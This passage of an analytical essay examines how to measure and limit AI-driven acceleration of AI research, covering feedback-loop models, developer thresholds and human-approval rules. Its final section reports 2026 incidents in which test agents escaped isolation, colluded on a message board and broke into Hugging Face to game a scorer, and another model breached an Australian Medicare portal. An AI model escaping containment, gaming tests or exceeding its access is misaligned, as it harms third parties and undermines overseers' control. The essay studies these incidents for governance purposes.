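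Ord thinks the generation time probably can't shrink below some minimum. A successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades, and a better method for the long first phase of training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that loop changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so its gains should soon run out. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the loop, settle into faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

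The absence of an asymptote is little reassurance to someone drawing a line, because a rise from 2 to 1.1 million is alarming whether or not the curve eventually goes to infinity. Ord himself points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

Generation time is a better measure than doubling time of how long people have to react. Doubling time can shrink simply because each trip around the feedback loop adds more. If a new generation still takes four months, an outside body has four months to examine the last one, even if the next is a very large step.

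### Estimates of the loop's strength

Forethought, a research organization, asks what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. It uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where software improvements alone make progress faster and faster.

Its simplest model has one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can support two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. The boundary between slowing and accelerating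 progress is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before.

Forethought expresses the strength of this loop as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Its threshold is 1, like that of Ord's r, though the scales otherwise differ (1.4 on Forethought's scale corresponds to an r of about 1.3). Researchers can already estimate this measure from the progress human researchers have made. Epoch estimated 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need.

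Forethought first raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for kinds of improvement that these studies leave out. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year, and the researchers in its scenario would not. This is a reasonable way to make a guess, but the adjustments are about as large as the final range. Because 1 lies well inside that range, the estimate doesn't establish whether the value is above or below 1, which Fermi could determine for his reactor even when the value was 1.0006.

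The speed of progress depends heavily on which side of the threshold the value falls. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At a value of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. At a value of 3, each takes 63 percent as long as the last, and five take about 73 days. Forethought very roughly compares the slower case to the pace at which the best systems were improving when it wrote, including the contribution of hardware growth. An inspector who only counted chips would see no change in either case.

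Training time might slow the loop, since the largest runs take months. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. For instance, a 30-fold gain could cut the length of a run to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Repeated often enough, this might bring training time close to zero, so Forethought expects training to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some minimum. Past training runs don't show which view is right, because nobody has yet had reason to shorten runs as far as possible.

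Even a precise estimate would not settle whether growth becomes singular, because that depends on returns at every later level of capability, and measurements cover only the levels already reached. Weak returns now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord describes a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the curve would never have an asymptote, though many people would take it for the start of a runaway. He concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

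### How each camp accounts for the other's evidence

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the workshop's findings. Participants often talked past one another because they had different mental models of how automation would proceed. The organizers described four of these models.

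In one scenario, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and the boost it gives to productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold. Obstacles appear, but research is moving fast enough to overcome them quickly. The other scenario begins the same way, but progress stalls because each gain in capability yields too little additional research to produce the next.

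The third model is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that as one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. If AI did 90 percent of research work instantly and people had to do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, but no faster.

In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people remain central to research even if it moves very quickly.

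Early on, all four models predict roughly the same observations. AI takes over more tasks, but some remain hard to automate. At the time of the workshop, a skeptic could cite frontier models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard as evidence of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected an explosion could blame clumsy software tools and predict that performance would jump once the tools improved. If that person pointed to the growing share of automated tasks, the skeptic could reply that these were the easiest tasks to specify and grade, so rapid progress on them only meant that progress would stall sooner.

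Neither reply is unreasonable, but both can be given after almost any result. It would help if each side predicted which tasks AI would still fail at on a given date, though a side that was wrong could still revise the date instead of changing its mind.

The organizers also divided the work of AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Benchmarks existed for the lower two levels, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the upper two. A realistic test of research strategy would need an entire research environment, with code, data and records of past experiments, and companies keep theirs private.

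Because full automation requires the top rung, data about that rung may appear only shortly before full automation, when there is little time left to use it. As a partial remedy, the organizers suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from each rung to the next. Fermi extrapolated in a similar way in Chicago, but his layers were all about four inches thick, and nobody knows how far apart these rungs are.

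Outsiders also have only patchy information about AI research inside companies, which disclose it voluntarily and have commercial reasons to be selective. Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, and OpenAI has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible. They also warned that an enormous acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it.

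### The time that experiments take, and a proposed threshold

One reason to expect a slower loop is that ideas still have to be tested. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but does not shorten the test. In his simulation, a highly intelligent agent picks the best available idea 90 percent of the time and an ordinary agent 10 percent of the time. Otherwise, both choose at random. The highly intelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast, no matter how many bad ideas there are, and its advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times in the simulated scenarios. When tests took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

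The ninefold limit follows from assuming that the ordinary agent already finds the best idea one time in ten and that no agent can invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, so his argument is stronger against a sudden transformation of medicine or manufacturing than against rapid feedback within AI research. It still supports Ord's floor, as long as large training runs remain the only reliable way to test whether an idea works.

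Others have looked for a natural threshold in the AI systems themselves. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines have a "critical size" of complexity, below which they can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines at least as complex as themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an equivalent for self-improving AI, called the introspection threshold. A system would cross this threshold if it could simulate its own operation and use a sufficiently complete description of itself to choose changes.

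They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to prove that programs of this kind can exist. Within their formal model, they also conjecture that a system cannot keep improving itself without this ability. They judge that current language models have only a partial version of this ability, and note that most existing self-improvement loops flatten out after a few rounds or depend on tests that people supply.

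If the conjecture were right, this would be a difference in kind that comes before the danger, which is what negotiators would want. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single number measures a language model's complexity, so they define the threshold by what a system can do, which leaves inspectors without a number to check. The threshold also applies only to a system that improves itself without help. A company in which many AI agents and a few engineers train the next model could repeat the cycle of improvement very quickly without any one system crossing the threshold.

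### What AI would need to resemble the reactor

The closest AI counterpart to the multiplication factor is a comparison between one doubling and the next, as in Forethought's model. The comparison is between how much more research the next doubling needs and how much more research the improved systems can do. Estimating it would require recording the labor that people and AI systems put into each generation, the computing power they used for experiments, and the resulting gain on a scale chosen beforehand. Toner and colleagues suggest several useful records, including the computing power needed to reach a fixed training result, the size of the tasks researchers hand to AI, and the split of computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI.

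A company could also copy the daily check with the cadmium strips by giving matched research teams the same computing budget, letting only some of them use the newest model, and comparing their results. This would measure AI's contribution directly, well before full automation. It would work best for projects that last days or weeks. It would be less useful for judging how much AI helps teams choose a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was right.

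Choosing a scale is a harder problem, because neutrons can be counted but capability has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when plotted as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Two analysts could therefore look at the same record of AI progress and disagree in good faith about whether it is accelerating. Ord shows that singular growth would appear on either scale, but that applies to curves followed all the way to infinity, and real data stop long before then. Rival governments would have to agree on a scale before either knew which choice would favor it.

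The generation time seems the most practical measure to watch. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it, especially for the long first phase of training and for the later phase in which models practice on problems with checkable answers. An outsider could verify the start and end dates of a large training run more easily than a company's estimate of its own productivity. If the generation time fell from months to weeks, everyone would know that there was less time to respond, even if they still disagreed about r. The figure would not reflect improvements that need no new training run, such as better software around an existing model.

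Even with good readings, AI research would be harder to control than the reactor was. Fermi's team owned the pile, read the counters and could stop the reaction with a single strip of cadmium. With AI, two rival governments would each depend on readings from the other's companies, and a company that reported a dangerous value would give its competitors a reason to demand that it stop.

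## OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for AI-driven research at which they would add safeguards or stop. These thresholds are voluntary, and no rival has agreed to them. But they are the most direct attempts so far to define a limit for recursive self-improvement, and governments looking for wording would probably start with them. All three companies placed their thresholds at the discontinuity itself or just before it.

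### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards working while it is still developing the model.

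A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is that a model produces a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. If either indicator appears, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

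This wording dates from April 2025. A forum post from that month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond at the Critical levels. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached one. But on August 7, 2026, the company announced that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It did not disclose that it was rewriting the framework until August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the company needed "a broader approach" than the existing framework.

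The new version does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, but it describes how the company currently contains, tests and monitors models. Earlier that month, OpenAI rated another model Critical under its framework, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2025 definitions, including the one for self-improvement, therefore still seem to be in force.

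### Thirty months of progress before the line registers

OpenAI does not specify how long "several months" is. If it means six, and progress runs at exactly five times its 2024 speed, the company will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the lagging indicator is met. With a new generation every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, it will have finished six generations and be halfway through the seventh.

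The table gives the number of months of old-pace progress that a developer would make before a window of each length closes.

| Speed compared with 2024 | 3-month window | 6-month window | 9-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 times | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 30 | 60 | 90 |

These figures leave out the time it takes to reach the higher speed. If progress sped up steadily from its old pace to five times that pace over half a year, those six months would add another 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace, for a total of four years. In May 2026, the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* put the lag at roughly three years. That is slightly more than the simple multiplication gives, but the post treats it as charitable because the estimate assumes that the acceleration stops at exactly five times the old pace.

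The lag would matter less if the leading indicator appeared first. The post dismisses that indicator as too late to be useful because a model would already have to do AI research better than the best people, but this seems too harsh. A superhuman research agent would still need computing power and at least one training cycle before its work led to a better model, so recognizing it promptly might save months. The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI names no test for such an agent. The organizers of the CSET workshop also knew of no test for the upper levels of research, which the agent would have to master.

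### Who decides, and with what measurements

The May post also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. The system card for GPT-5.5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) reports that outside groups evaluated the biological and cybersecurity risks. These groups included the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, for cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute. The post found no outside evaluator for self-improvement. An advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether to treat a level as reached, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, overseen by a board committee.

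Outsiders could not easily check the decision. OpenAI defines a generation by one example, the step from o1 to o3, and gives no method for deciding whether a later improvement is equivalent. Counting model names won't work, because a developer can release three small updates or one large one. A common scale of capability might work, but good tests often stop being informative when models approach the maximum score. The post proposes that independent bodies make the decision using a concrete threshold, and tentatively suggests a two-month time horizon.

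Under an exception that the post calls an escape hatch, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. A conditional promise between rivals isn't necessarily bad, because each side in Schelling's cases also kept to a limit only as long as it expected the other to. But here OpenAI would decide on its own whether the other side had broken the limit, and rivals would be most likely to disagree about that.

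OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the post directly, but some of its later actions bear on the criticism. In September 2026 it proposed international technical standards, with shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI does not intend the proposal as a system for licensing or approving models. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay described in Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. He thought company frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards, possibly enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

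In November OpenAI brought in assessors from four outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This partly answers the complaint about self-certification, but it does not give anyone outside the company the job of deciding whether AI research there has sped up fivefold.

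### Anthropic's test of a doubling

Anthropic set its threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, and counts only acceleration that AI itself causes. A company that progressed twice as fast because it bought many more chips would not have crossed the threshold. This restriction ties the threshold more closely to the feared feedback loop, but it requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody observes.

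A doubling would register much sooner than a fivefold speed-up. If either had to last six months to count, the developer would by then have made progress that would have taken 12 months at the old pace with a doubling, or 30 months with a fivefold speed-up. But a smaller change is harder to detect. The May post cites Epoch's wide interval for algorithmic progress (4.5 to 14.3 months per doubling) and suggests that the uncertainty might make even a fivefold acceleration undetectable.

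A rough calculation supports only part of that. If analysts estimated the pace of progress before and after a change, each time with the same relative error as Epoch, and the errors were independent, a true fivefold speed-up would give an interval of about 2.2 to 11 times the old pace. Analysts would know that progress had sped up a lot, but not whether it was by three times or ten. A true doubling would give an interval of about 0.9 to 4.5, so they couldn't rule out that the pace hadn't increased. The assumed error is also optimistic, since Epoch drew on a decade of data and a company would have only months. Anthropic's threshold comes earlier than OpenAI's, but a determined skeptic could deny for longer that anyone had crossed it.

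The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two comparable levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The acceleration level is a lagging indicator, like OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. The automation level could give some warning, and comparing a model with an actual team and its cost is at least more definite than asking whether the model is superhuman.

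### A negative finding and a rising index

Anthropic's assessments have depended heavily on judgment. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, considered an earlier threshold, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought replacement was unlikely within three months even with better tools around the model, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible.

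Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered that this was likely or already possible. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be such a replacement. Several of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile, so the follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic did not question the other eleven in the same way, so the follow-up could only lower the count. The company expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

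The later system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also reported a negative finding on acceleration. Such a finding holds if progress has not doubled, or if it has doubled for reasons other than Claude, such as more staff or computing power. It therefore doesn't imply that Claude contributes little.

Claude "led" less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research in February and 26 percent in August, according to the company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. This need not contradict the system cards, because the index measures who leads the work, while the threshold concerns how fast research moves overall. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace.

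But that calculation leaves out Claude's help with the work that people lead. If that help made the remaining 74 percent go one and a half times as fast, total speed would slightly more than double. The index is therefore consistent with a negative finding but doesn't support it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so any bias in how Claude judges AI contributions would directly bias the figure.

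The index may give a more useful warning than the threshold. It rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months while the official finding stayed negative. If it kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead about half the work by early 2027. A limit on the index would still be arbitrary, since no natural break separates 49 percent from 51, but officials could see the index approaching it. They would first need someone other than Claude's developer to check the ratings.

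OpenAI publishes similar figures. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). That sounds much like OpenAI's description of its High level, an assistant for every researcher, but a day of agent work is not necessarily worth a day of a mid-career engineer's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to its research.

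The same update includes a survey that allows a crude estimate of the speed-up. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this answer means that the median researcher thinks six people with agents are worth ten without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The company's overall progress has probably gained less than that, because adding labor helps less when computing power stays the same. Stated preferences like these are weak evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI may be approaching Anthropic's threshold and is still far from its own.

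### Treating a level as reached when nobody can rule it out

Developers sometimes act before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025, a month after describing its preparations for models at the High level in biology, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. On August 7, 2026, it applied the same reasoning to a Critical level for the first time. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

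This practice reverses the usual burden of proof by counting a model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't. The reversal makes scientific sense because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a test only sets a lower bound on what a model can do, and better software around the model may bring out more. With Astra, the practice let OpenAI act 25 days before it was confident. This is an improvement when recognition comes late because the same evidence fits several futures, since nobody has to wait for evidence that distinguishes them.

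OpenAI still did not recognize the capability early. Critical safeguards are supposed to apply during development, but OpenAI learned that it might need them only after it had developed a model with the capability. It had already required monitoring for Astra's training and evaluation runs that used tools, but it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools only after August 7, as it explained later that month. In 2025, the company had promised to start preparing safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, but it evidently had only some of them ready.

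Self-improvement would be harder to handle this way than cybersecurity. Evaluators can give a model a hardened system to attack and have an answer within days. A lasting fivefold acceleration has to be measured across a whole company over many months, so no test of a single model can rule it out. OpenAI could instead apply the practice to its leading indicator and assume that a model is a superhuman researcher unless it clearly fails some test. But Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 shows that models can outgrow the available tests. BusinessToday's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* reports Pachocki's warning that it is becoming harder to know "exactly how capable" AI is. If he is right, a developer that applied the practice honestly would find more and more capabilities that it could not rule out.

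When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, it had to add safeguards but could still sell the product. If it admitted that it could not rule out Critical self-improvement, it would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while a competitor might be just behind. A company in that position would have a strong incentive to accept evidence that its model is below the dangerous level.

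Partly because of the Critical cyber rating, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also cited the separate breach of Hugging Face. Within weeks it was releasing Astra with additional safeguards, and in November it gave a small group of vetted customers a more specialized cyber model with the same rating. The Critical level worked as a checkpoint at which a developer slows down, adds protection and then continues. That may be a sensible way to run a company, but Schelling's firebreak depended on neither side crossing it. If developers pass Critical levels several times without disaster, rivals may come to see passing the next one as normal.

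### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were split on whether a good way to deal with this risk was to set a red line, which the interviewers defined as a limit that should trigger a big response by developers or governments. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the researchers' reasons are more informative than the numbers.

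A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic instead tied their thresholds closely to the feared acceleration in AI research, so the thresholds are vague and it takes time to tell when they have been crossed.

Participants also disagreed about timing. One former company researcher worried that a red line drawn too early would hold back useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another participant predicted that fully automating some tasks might be "not that big of a deal" and make an earlier limit look silly. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schelling's view of why simple limits work.

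Some of the skeptics wanted companies to report on their progress instead, and almost all the participants favored some form of transparency. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep them internal, a rival government could not learn much by testing the products on sale. Reporting would help with this problem, which fixed thresholds don't address, but it would not by itself establish how to respond when the reported number goes up.

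In one of the interviews, a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared mostly about applications. This is one person's impression from 2025, but if it is right, the two sides may not both see an intelligence explosion as the obvious thing to limit.

### Approval by a human

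A ban on AI improving itself without people would avoid the question of how much acceleration is too much. Scientists have proposed such bans to governments. Field and colleagues quote a statement from a dialogue in Beijing that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The letter left the choice of lines to governments, but its organizers discussed self-improvement without human authorization as one example.

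OpenAI takes a similar position. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as writing that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. In principle, this limit resembles Schelling's "no gas", because either a human takes part or none does.

But a human who only approves what AI systems decide would satisfy the rule without slowing the work much. Suppose AI agents propose 200 changes to the next model every day, each with test results showing that it helps. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can approve them all in under seven hours. Every change has then had explicit human approval, but the reviewer has had no time to understand any of them, and the cycle of improvement runs almost as fast as it would have without the reviewer. A competitive company would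 be under pressure to use its reviewers this way.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and sorted the systems into three groups by degree of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal such as a test suite is used to evaluate changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the published work falls short of open-ended self-improvement, and people still audit the results, though Chen and colleagues caution that they can see only what companies choose to publish.

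A company could move from the first arrangement almost to the third by giving its reviewers less time and more changes to approve. It would never remove the last human, so it would never cross a line drawn at full autonomy. To close this gap, a rule would have to require that reviewers understand a change well enough to reject it, and inspectors would need some evidence that they do. Inspectors might measure how often reviewers refuse a change, how long they take, or how many planted faults they catch. Negotiators would again have to choose a value for each of these quantities. Chen and colleagues identify measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the most neglected part of the field.

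## The agent breaches of 2026 and how long they went unrecognized

Mild cases of loss of control occurred in 2026, although nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered computer systems without authorization. The known damage was limited. Because these events have dates, they give some evidence of how quickly people notice when AI acts outside its limits.

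### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model not intended for release, could exploit security flaws. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

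The agents were trying to score well on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automated scorer worked and trick it. Many of them may have had no honest way to pass. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board.

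Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about agents tampering with OpenAI's internal systems led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

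OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. Around May 26, eight weeks before anyone made the connection, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over a piece of shared software. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time what the communication between agents meant.

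These signs were ambiguous in the way Yudkowsky described. A hacking test normally produces suspicious network activity, so each alert had an innocent explanation. No outsider has checked how much sooner OpenAI could have understood the alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. Their work also did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response.

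### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble getting the data and broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

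OpenAI found this breach because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search through billions of earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister told the public on September 24.

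The breach became public after 97 days. OpenAI didn't know about it for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The news took another nine days to pass through the government and five more to reach the public. Only the first delay was a failure of recognition, so better detection would not have shortened the others.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more facts before contacting those affected. The reason is understandable, but the extra month did not produce a complete account. OpenAI's September 10 email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but by the end of the month the company said the model had accessed them. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written, according to Information Age's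 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Detection and disclosure compared

Other developers had similar cases. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations, beginning in April. A case involving Google's Gemini occurred in May and was confirmed in September.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party or public knew | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
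|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced an attack on July 16 and learned the source on July 20; public learned the source on July 21 | 9 days | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Agency emailed on September 10; public told on September 24 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public |
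| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By July 30 | Public told on July 30 | Three to four months for both lags together, counting from the earliest breach | |
| Gemini | May | By September | September | Three to five months for both lags together | |

In the last two cases, the developers may have known about the breaches long before they disclosed them. These dates therefore show how long the public waited to find out, which matters to a rival government, but they are poor evidence that developers are slow to notice breaches.

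For four days after Hugging Face publicly identified its attacker as an AI agent, it could not say whose agent it was. If the target had been a rival power's ministry, officials would have had to decide during those days whether the breach was an accident or a deliberate attack, and OpenAI could not have told them which it was.

### Degrees of loss of control

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a capable system is either under human control or not. They treat it as a matter of degree. A chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions has technically escaped control, and so has a superintelligent system that resists shutdown and gathers resources worldwide, but the two call for very different responses.

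Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, uses a scale with three bands. A "deviation" causes harm, but not on a national scale. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5 instead.

All the breaches of 2026 look like deviations on Apollo's scale. They are harder to classify under the Institute's definition, which says an operator has lost control when it can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any time in July, but had no reason to while it didn't know what they were doing. The definition doesn't specify whether an unused ability to intervene counts as control.

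If loss of control comes in degrees, most of the scale has no natural place to draw a line. The sharpest boundary is between bounded and strict loss of control, because it depends on whether recovery is possible. But people could establish that recovery is impossible only by trying and failing, perhaps for years. A limit set where bounded loss of control begins would be reached earlier, though negotiators would have to agree on how much damage counts as national.

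Loss of control may also occur without a breach. Bollinger and colleagues cite an argument by Jan Kulveit and others that ordinary improvements in AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy and government without any system seeking power. In that case, there would be no date from which to measure a detection lag.

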